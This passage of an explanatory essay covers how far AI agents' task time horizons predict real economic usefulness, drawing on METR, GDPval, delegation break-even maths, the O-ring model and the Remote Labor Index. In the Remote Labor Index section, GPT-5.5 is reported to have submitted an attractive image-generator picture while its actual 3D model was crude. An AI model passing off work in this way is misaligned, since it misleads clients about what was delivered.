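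Errors in the estimated task times would flatten the curve too. In the researchers' simulation, the typical estimate had to be off by a factor of 5.5 to reduce the slope from 1.08 to 0.27, which they consider implausible. But METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its staff on the same work, so the time a task takes can vary that much between people. Noisy estimates may therefore explain some of the flatness, though probably not most of it.

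METR's concentration on software can't be the main reason either. Slopes varied between groups of occupations, from 0.39 in personal care and service to no detectable slope in about half the groups, including legal work. If software work itself made success fall quickly with task length, computer and mathematical occupations should have had a steep slope, but theirs was 0.29, barely steeper than the average.

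A more likely explanation is that the models had to produce different kinds of work. METR's agents work through many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil everything that follows, whereas the models in the MIT survey wrote one answer of at most 700 words. A tenth of the ratings were for tasks that would take a person 25 hours or more, and a page or two of text seems unlikely to be the whole product of three days' work. The raters may have estimated the time for the full task but judged only the written part. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the word limit should have hurt the models most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. But the limit could equally have made long tasks easier by reducing them to a short memo.

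The researchers' mathematical account of the slope supports the same conclusion. They assume that a task requires a chain of critical steps, each dependent on the last, and that success falls quickly only if longer tasks have much longer chains. Writing advice on ten separate complaints takes longer than writing advice on one, but an error about the third complaint doesn't affect the advice on the fourth. The steps in debugging a program depend on each other much more.

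The choice of tasks probably flattened the curve further. The researchers left out work that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, and supplied all the information needed. Long tasks are more likely to involve such things, so the survey may have excluded many of the long tasks that AI would fail.

Scoring also differs. METR's mostly automatic checks can fail a run over one defect, whereas a human reader can forgive a small flaw or miss a serious one. Leniency alone can't explain the result, because the curve was no steeper when Mertens and colleagues counted only answers with the top score. But if readers miss errors more often in answers to long tasks, that would affect the results at every score threshold.

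The flat curve is therefore good evidence about written work for which someone has already gathered the information. METR's steeper curve, even though it comes from software tasks, is the safer guide to jobs in which an agent must find information, use several programs and build on its own results.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval test falls between the two kinds of study, because experts judge the results but the work involves more than a short written answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People in these occupations, who include lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers, together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished example of each. The average task takes an expert about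 seven hours, and the results include spreadsheets, slides, videos and engineering drawings.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model in the first round was Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Models did best on tasks of less than two hours, and their results got steadily worse as tasks got longer, so task length still has an effect when humans do the grading. Experts most often preferred the professional's work because the model had not fully followed the instructions, which is consistent with the idea that longer tasks offer more chances to make mistakes.

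Scores have risen very quickly. The 2026 update of *GDPval* by Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at about 74 percent. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, compared with 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the pace the MIT survey found, a score of 47.6 percent would have risen by only about five points in half a year. Part of the gain may come from developers tuning their models to the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, but improvement on long professional tasks can evidently be both broad and abrupt.

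Newer models are harder to compare with people. OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs the same tasks with agents that can browse the web and use a command line. Its leaders in late November were Claude Opus 5.5 with 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, too close to separate. These scores are Elo ratings, which measure how often one model's work beats another's, so they can't be converted into a success rate against professionals.

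A score of 84.9 percent also doesn't mean that an employer could delegate 84.9 percent of the work. When experts reviewed the cases GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29 percent of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Work that matched the professional's could also be flawed, because the professional's version may have had faults.

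Each task in the test is also a single, well-specified piece of work, smaller than a whole freelance project. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. Models can also do much worse when they are tested on an organization's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

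## When handing a task to an agent saves time

An agent that succeeds half the time can save or waste hours of its user's time, depending mostly on how long its work takes to check. The estimate that an agent would complete 19 hours of the invented office job did not include the time someone spends explaining each task and checking the work.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a task takes T hours by hand. To hand it to an agent, a person spends s hours specifying it and v hours checking the result, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the check catches every failure and the person then redoes the task from scratch, the expected human time is s + v + (1 − p)T. Delegation saves time when that is less than T, which simplifies to:

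pT > s + v

The left side is the work the person can expect to avoid, and the right side is the work delegation adds. The agent's running time doesn't count as long as the person has something else to do.

Suppose an eight-hour task takes 15 minutes to specify, and an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing it. If the agent fails, the person does the task themselves, so they can expect to spend four hours on it instead of eight. If checking the agent's work takes one hour, the expected human time is 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25 hours, a saving of 2.75 hours. The saving disappears once checking takes 3.75 hours. If checking takes 4.5 hours, the total is 8.75 hours, which is longer than doing the task alone.

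T has to be the time the task would take the person who would otherwise do it. METR's own staff were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders, so a task that METR would count as eight hours might take the regular worker 27 to 96 minutes. Even at 96 minutes, that worker would avoid only 48 minutes of work on average, less than the 75 minutes of specifying and checking in the better case above. Someone who knows the work well may check it faster, though.

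The rule also uses one average time for all tasks. As *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out, an agent's success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the cases left to people take longer than average. If the tasks the agent completes take four hours by hand and the ones it fails take twelve, the average is still eight hours and the success rate is still 50 percent, but the expected human time with one-hour checks rises from 5.25 to 7.25 hours.

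Patwardhan and colleagues applied nearly the same formula to GDPval, but added the model's running time and left out the time needed to specify the task. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27 percent as long, to assess a model's version. They counted a model's attempt as a success only when the expert preferred the model's version.

| Model | Success rate | Speedup with one attempt | Speedup with repeated attempts |
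|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A speedup below 1 means using the model took longer than working without it. These figures are probably too low for the better models, because experts found much of GPT-5's losing work acceptable and would not have had to redo all of it. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that GPT-5's speedup would be about 3.6 if failed drafts took no time to fix. A perfect model of the same speed could not exceed that speedup, because a person would still spend 109 minutes on every task.

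OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of comparisons. With the same checking and running times, that rate would give a speedup of about 2.3, so better models have already achieved much of the speedup possible without faster checking. On harder work, success rates are still the main obstacle. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored only 12 percent. If that were the success rate on an eight-hour task, specifying and checking would have to take less than 58 minutes in total for the agent to save time.

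Handing off a longer task can save more time, but agents fail at longer tasks more often. The table below assumes that the agent has a 2-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6, that specifying each task takes six minutes, and that checking takes 27 percent of the task's length.

| Task length | Success rate | Specifying and checking | Expected time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
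| 1 hour | 65% | 22 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 2 hours | 50% | 38 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 4 hours | 35% | 71 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8 hours | 23% | 136 minutes | 24 minutes lost |

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 74 percent of the eight-hour tasks and save an average of 3 hours 40 minutes per task. A longer horizon can therefore turn a task from a loss of time into a large saving, even if checking gets no faster.

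### Errors that review misses

A check can miss failures. Suppose the one-hour check in the eight-hour example misses a tenth of them, so that one task in 20 goes out wrong. The person now spends an average of 4.85 hours per task instead of 5.25, but only because they redo fewer failed tasks. Delegating saves 3.15 hours per task, or 63 hours over 20 tasks, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error takes less than 63 hours to fix.

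This calculation assumes the person would have made no mistakes working alone. Lijo's version drops that assumption by comparing the errors left in finished work with and without AI. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task and calls the result the break-even defect cost.

Lijo applies the measure to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if each wrong answer wasted less than about 47 minutes. That is barely longer than the task took without AI, and a wrong recommendation to a client would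 usually waste far more.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as on the agent. In one of Lijo's examples, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, fixing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. As long as the agent's error rate stays above that level, a tenfold drop saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but 0.85 percent of drafts still go out wrong because a sensible reviewer checks a better agent's work less. In this model, better agents save time but don't reduce the share of drafts that go out wrong until they are good enough to use unchecked.

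The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumption that the chance of finding an error is the same in every minute of review. A more general result is that people who trust an agent too much work faster and let more errors through. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks the agent makes a tenth as many errors as it does saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the harm from the extra errors is included.

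### Sharing one review between several steps

Checking costs less per step if a single review covers several of them. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a fixed sequence of steps that all have to be done. When AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, a worker checks only the final result. If it is wrong, the AI attempts the whole chain again. The expected human time is:

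t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time it takes to prompt the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the chance that one step succeeds. The main difference from the break-even rule is that nobody redoes a failed chain by hand.

One of their examples has three steps, with times in arbitrary units:

| Step | Time by hand | Human time per AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected human time if AI does only this step |
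|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, the first two take less time by hand and only the third should go to AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The chain fails about three times in four, but checking each attempt takes only 4 units, and the worker avoids 31 units of manual work. The firm therefore gives AI the second step even though a person does that step better.

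This result depends on the demanding assumption that checking the final output takes no longer than checking the third step alone and still reveals mistakes in the first two. If each check took more than about 9 units, the chain would lose its advantage. Demirer and colleagues reply that the mechanism still works as long as adding a step to the chain adds less checking time than doing that step separately would take. That is plausible for a program, where an early mistake often makes the final version crash, but a reader of a polished report may have no way to tell that the agent started from the wrong data.

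Steps can share a review only if they are next to each other. Another example has two easy steps, which each take 8 units by hand or 6 per AI attempt with a 70 percent success rate, and two hard steps with the same figures as the second step above. If easy and hard steps alternate, the worker has to check each easy step separately. Each would then take an expected 8.6 units with AI, so doing all four steps by hand takes fewer units, 28 in total. If the two easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both for an expected 12.2 units instead of 16, and the total falls to about 24. The number of steps AI can do is the same in both cases.

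To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues looked at where people already use AI. They had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's O\*NET tasks in order and used conversations with Claude to identify the tasks people do with AI. They also studied 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, whose order practitioners had recorded. Runs of consecutive AI steps were longer than chance would produce but short, averaging 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. After controls for the kind of work, a step was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if a neighboring step did.

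The evidence on scattered steps is weaker. In the business processes, people used AI less where the steps it could do were more spread out, but there was no clear effect in O\*NET. This may be because the business processes had a recorded order of steps, which is more reliable than the order a language model guessed for O\*NET. All these results are correlations, and none of the data show whether workers checked several steps at once. Neighboring steps may also resemble each other in ways the controls missed.

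Longer horizons make it practical to give AI longer chains of steps. If each of four steps succeeds 70 percent of the time, a worker needs 4.2 attempts on average to get a correct result from the whole chain. At 95 percent, the average is 1.2. The gains can arrive suddenly, because a small improvement in AI may make a different way of organizing the work the better choice. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues vary a measure of AI quality from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, uses it only for the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and above that has AI do both steps with one review.

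People seem to be giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. But the study, most of whose authors work at OpenAI, measures what people asked for and not how long they spent checking the results.

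### O-ring production

A bad step can also ruin good work around it. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains* explains, output in Kremer's model is the product of the qualities of all the tasks, not their sum:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

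Suppose a job has ten tasks and its output depends on the product of their qualities. If each task has a quality of 0.99, output is 90% of its maximum. If one task drops to 0.5, output falls to 46%, and perfecting the other nine would raise it only to 50%. An agent that does nine tenths of a job very well may therefore add little if it does the last tenth badly.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When machines take over some of them, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose a worker does four tasks, each with a quality of 0.8, so output is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Machines then take over three and do them at 0.95, which gives the worker four times as long for the fourth. If the worker also reaches 0.95, output roughly doubles to 0.81.

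The remaining human task has also become more valuable. Before automation, raising its quality by 0.1 would have added 0.05 to output, because the qualities of the other three tasks multiplied to only 0.51. Now they multiply to 0.86, and the same improvement adds 0.09. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation for this reason. They also find that measures of exposure that add up the tasks a machine can do overstate how many workers it displaces, and that automation may be profitable only if a firm automates several tasks together, even when the machines improve gradually.

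None of this guarantees that people keep their jobs. If each worker produces twice as much and customers don't want twice as much, the firm needs fewer workers. The last human task also keeps its higher value only until a machine can do it well. And many jobs don't fit the O-ring model. A programmer whose code only partly works is no use, as aleximas observes, but a clerk who mishandles one of 40 separate queries has still handled the other 39. The model fits projects whose parts depend on each other, which are also the ones where long horizons should matter most.

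### When retries and checks are cheap

Much of the human time counted so far goes to checking and redoing the agent's work, and some tasks require neither. A programmer can let an agent keep trying until its code passes a set of tests that a computer runs in seconds. If each attempt at the eight-hour task has an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts give a 97 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The expected human time falls to about half an hour, half of it for specifying the task. Someone who could test all their work this way would have little reason to care about a 50 percent success rate.

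Retries can save time even when a person checks every attempt. If checking takes an hour, retrying until the agent succeeds reduces the expected human time from 5.25 hours to 2.25. If checking takes 4.5 hours, retrying deepens the loss, increasing the expected time from 8.75 hours to 9.25. In the GDPval results, repeated attempts likewise raise GPT-5's speedup but cut GPT-4o's roughly in half.

Retries help less when attempts fail for the same reason. GPT-5 failed a third of two-hour tasks on every attempt. If the same were true of eight-hour tasks, a person would have to do that third even after unlimited attempts, and the expected human time would be about 2.9 hours per task if checking took no time. That is still much less than eight hours, and a later model may succeed at tasks that an earlier one always fails.

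Imperfect checks are a more serious problem, because repeated attempts give wrong answers more chances to pass. Suppose an automatic check accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, about 9 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, but if it is right only a tenth of the time, about 47 percent are wrong. Retrying is therefore safest where the agent is already fairly good or the check is very strict. Much professional work has no strict check. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with GDPval's experts 66 percent of the time, but the experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time.

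AI reviewers can also check too little. Lijo had one Claude model review financial briefs drafted by another, with a wrong figure planted in 30 percent of them. The reviewer let no errors through when it was given the true error rate. When told the rate was 3 percent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the 3 percent as unverified reduced that only to 17.5 percent. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so the errors that got through were ones it hadn't checked. This small test of a single model suggests that automated review needs reliable information about how often the work is wrong.

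AI can make human review much cheaper without replacing it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food-assistance payments in 27 US jurisdictions. Human review targeted by risk cost a median of 4.2 times as much as combining AI flags with ordinary review when a person needed 10 minutes to check each flag, and 8 times as much when they needed 2.5 minutes. The ratio fell to 2.5 when ordinary review caught more errors.

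When a task recurs often, a company can eventually stop checking the agent's work. Lijo calculates how many drafts must be checked, without finding an error, to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent's error rate is below a given level. The number is about three divided by that level, or about 350 drafts for the 0.85 percent threshold. A company that produces the same kind of brief every day could check that many within a year or so, but one that hands over a different eight-hour project each time will never have enough similar drafts to check. Longer and more varied tasks may therefore need human review even after agents have become good at them.

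If checking and retries take no human time, the main work left for people is specifying the task. They can reduce that work by writing instructions once and reusing them. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6 percent of Codex users use such reusable instructions, called skills. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) compared about 888,000 published skill files with the tasks in O\*NET. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, the tasks of higher-paid occupations matched the files more closely, but among those that require a master's degree or more, they matched less closely. The best-paid work may be hard to spell out in advance, or the people who do it may choose not to write it down. Lee and colleagues can't yet tell which.

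## The drop-in remote worker

An experienced employee can often start work after a one-line request because they already know the clients, the files and what the boss will accept. An agent needs someone to supply all of that. A *drop-in remote worker* would be an AI that a firm could hire into a remote job and onboard like a person, without redesigning the work around it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularize the idea in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He described an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack and uses the company's software. It could work alone on a large project for the equivalent of several weeks and come back with the result. He thought AI was on course to do nearly every remote job by 2027, though he warned that the error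 bars were large. In his second essay, according to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he argued that a few more years of growth in computing power would let companies run the equivalent of up to 100 million such workers and set them to AI research.

AI companies describe their goals in similar terms. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that labs think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern" (quoted in Willison, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). OpenAI made an "automated research intern" one of its goals.

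These descriptions set very different standards. An intern can be useful under constant supervision, while Aschenbrenner's worker goes weeks without any. In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, set a higher standard, writing that after six months an AI video editor should understand his preferences and his audience as deeply as a human editor would. A freelancer only has to deliver one acceptable piece of work and may never hear from the client again. If one person expects the drop-in worker in two years and another in ten, they may have different workers in mind.

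### What the job consists of

Aschenbrenner thought the models of 2024 lacked three things. Like a new hire, GPT-4 started with no information about the company using it. It also couldn't operate a computer the way a person does or think about one problem for long. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and he estimated that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred of them coherently, about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, so a workweek of thought takes about 240,000 tokens and several months take millions.

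Models have since become far better at staying with one problem, which is also what a time horizon measures best. It covers the other parts of the job poorly or not at all:

| Part of the job | How far a time horizon measures it |
|---|---|
| Using a computer | Partly. Most of METR's tasks need only code and text, and horizons are much shorter when an agent has to work from the screen |
| Learning how a firm works from its documents and chats | Hardly at all. Each task comes with full instructions |
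| Remembering what happened weeks ago | Only within a single task |
| Getting better with practice | No. Every attempt starts from scratch |
| Knowing when to ask | No. The agent has nobody to ask |
| Managing its own workload | No. The agent gets one task at a time |

Preparing a tax return takes most of these abilities. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2026 people would be able to tell an AI to do their taxes. The agent would search email, shopping orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and file the form. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. He expected slow progress because an agent may have to work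 for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and because developers have far less data on people using computers than text.

Results from 2026 suggest that Patel was right to doubt the earlier date. In *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of them. On METR's curve, that success rate on tasks of that length would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes. Agents struggled most when they had to keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information or adapt to changing requirements, and a tax return can involve all of these.

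Agents may not stay this weak for long. By June 2026, recent models scored about 75 percent on the original OSWorld's two-minute tasks, roughly as well as people do. Horizons on screen-based work started from a much lower level than METR's main figures, but Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that they have grown about as fast, at roughly two doublings a year.

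### Adoption without redesign

The milestone matters economically because a firm could use such a worker right away. Any firm with remote staff already knows how to set up accounts, assign work and review the results. Weaker models require what Aschenbrenner calls "schlep", meaning that the firm has to change its procedures and build new systems before it gains much. He expected models to improve faster than firms could adapt to them, so most firms would still be working out how to use the weaker models when a drop-in worker arrived. The value they get from AI would then jump, which he compared to a sonic boom.

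The prospect of a drop-in worker could itself slow the adoption of today's agents. Suppose reorganizing a billing department around today's agents costs $500,000 and saves $200,000 a year. The firm gets its money back after two and a half years. If it expects a drop-in worker to make the new arrangement obsolete within two years, it is better off waiting.

The main objection is that firms will redesign their work long before such a worker exists, leaving few unchanged jobs for it to drop into. At an OpenAI forum event in March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that fitting AI into existing ways of working is still a little awkward, and that he expected more from new ways of working built around AI. He compared the present to the time when people had cars but the roads were still made for horses. Tao was talking about mathematics, but Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a similar point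 about the whole economy in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They say the Industrial Revolution needed simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived, as well as more horsepower.

New firms also have no old procedures to change. Clark expects organizations with few or no people to outcompete those that rely on human workers. If he is right, established firms that adapt slowly would lose customers, but their slowness would not delay the spread of AI very much.

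Patel argued instead, from his own experience, that large companies hadn't reorganized around AI by mid-2025 because it was hard to get normal human-like work out of the models, not because their managers were old-fashioned. If he was right, redesigning jobs can't make up for every ability the models lack. A firm can give an agent documents or break up its tasks, but it is much harder to design a job so that experience doesn't matter.

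### Whether AI can learn on the job

Patel based his argument on more than a hundred hours of trying to build AI tools for his podcast. He asked models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays. These are short language tasks, the kind models should do best, but he rated the results five out of ten. The larger problem was that the models never got better at them. A human editor notices what audiences respond to, thinks about past mistakes and gradually needs less correction, while a model's user can only keep rewriting the instructions.

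He compared this to teaching the saxophone without letting anyone practice. A student tries once and makes a mistake, so the teacher sends them away and writes a note for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play from these notes, however good they became.

Models do learn within one conversation. Patel found that after he rewrote a few of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Saving a summary helps only if it includes what later turns out to matter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

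Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. Bricken had said on the podcast that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel agreed that AI could do many of the tasks but thought it still couldn't work as an employee. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do. He expected that change to be dramatic, since copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learned.

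Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was one of two forecasters who replied in comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He disputed the claim that AI training differs in kind from human learning. People on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, he wrote, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, could work the same way. He said models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed many more examples to learn, but were improving in both respects. He added that something else limited agents on most useful tasks: in software, they still couldn't match a person who had three hours. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, so that comparison is already out of date. If Greenblatt was right about the limit, many more jobs should have become easy to automate since then.

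Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with most of the essay but gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research so much that an invention that seemed due in 2032 would arrive years earlier. The first versions of such learning could be crude, with a company retraining its model every week, and later every day, on records of its recent work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less skeptical than Patel on many points.

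By November 2026, Patel had come close to Kokotajlo's position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his view in large part because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

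Patel kept his claim about learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that GPT-6 could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but still "can't be my video editor". He changed his mind about how AI would overcome this limitation. If automated researchers make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, he thinks they will produce models as generally capable as people. His new date therefore depends on whether AI can do AI research without first learning on the job as people do, and it is not evidence that today's agents have become better employees.

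Forecasters still disagree widely about timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a trial of AI as a remote worker. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after checking them. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis.

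Each project consists of a brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished version. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project, and the median price was $200. In total, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991.

An agent receives the same brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The researchers also tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

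Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4 percent agreement among them, but this is weak evidence of reliability when an agent fails nearly every project. Evaluators who passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
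| Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Manus succeeded mostly on small jobs. According to Scale AI, the projects it completed were worth $1,720, or about 1.2 percent of the total value.

Fable 5's result first appeared in July 2026 as 16.1 percent. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reported that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8 percent. With only 240 projects, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 21 percent.

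Part of the sixfold increase since October comes from giving agents more resources. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. In July, they had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent criticized each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. These are reasonable things to give a worker, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the models themselves. A project that used all of Fable 5's budget would cost three quarters of the median freelance price, not including the cost of checking the result.

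Scale Labs lists no scores for later models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. They would probably do better, judging by Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests agents on 122 long professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9 percent, and GPT-6 Astra has 42.6 percent. But these tasks have checkable results, which much of the work in the Remote Labor Index lacks.

### Why long horizons don't carry over to freelance projects

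Claude Opus 4.6 completed 10 of the 240 projects in the index, although its horizon of about 12 hours was almost exactly the length of the median project. If METR's curve applied to freelance work, the model would have completed about half of them.

The two tests measure human time differently, which explains some of the gap. METR times people who are new to a problem, while the freelancers were specialists. If outsiders needed 5 to 18 times as long as the freelancers, the slowdown seen on METR's code, the curve would predict a success rate of roughly 12 to 25 percent, still roughly three to six times the actual rate.

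The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Fable 5 completed only 38 projects, so a decline as gentle as the one in the MIT survey could easily have gone unnoticed. But a decline as steep as METR's would have been hard to miss, because the model would have completed several times as many of the shorter half of the projects as of the longer half. Current models still can't do some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

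Human judging alone can't explain the gap, because experts also judge GDPval, and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent there but 6.25 percent on the index. GDPval includes some video and engineering drawings, but Mazeika and colleagues see its tasks as the writing, web research and administrative work that many professions share. The index contains far more design, animation and audio.

At launch, Scale AI examined hundreds of failed submissions and found four common problems, with many projects showing more than one:

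| Problem | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
| Quality below a professional standard | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work, such as a video that stops early or a missing source file | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% |

In one project, a client wanted a picture of an existing ring edited to show a different diamond cut. The agent ignored the picture and made two new rings that didn't match each other. Agents did best at creating things from scratch, such as a logo or a sound effect, and worst at editing existing work or following a detailed brief.

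METR's tasks give an agent fewer ways to fail like this. A program passes or fails its tests, and the agent can often run them itself. To check an animation, an agent has to watch it and hear whether it matches the voiceover, and to check a ring it has to open the design in the right software. In July, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that passed about 18 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people passed. Like the agents, the judge was bad at opening and inspecting the files.

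Newer models are improving on these points. Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and smoother animations than earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety thought none of the three Fable 5 examples it published would pass as finished work.

Even a much higher score would not prove that AI could hold a remote job. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, and each brief contains everything the freelancer needed, so it doesn't test onboarding, learning over several months or knowing when to ask questions. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness but consider its tasks too self-contained to show that AI can automate whole professions.

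### One researcher's job

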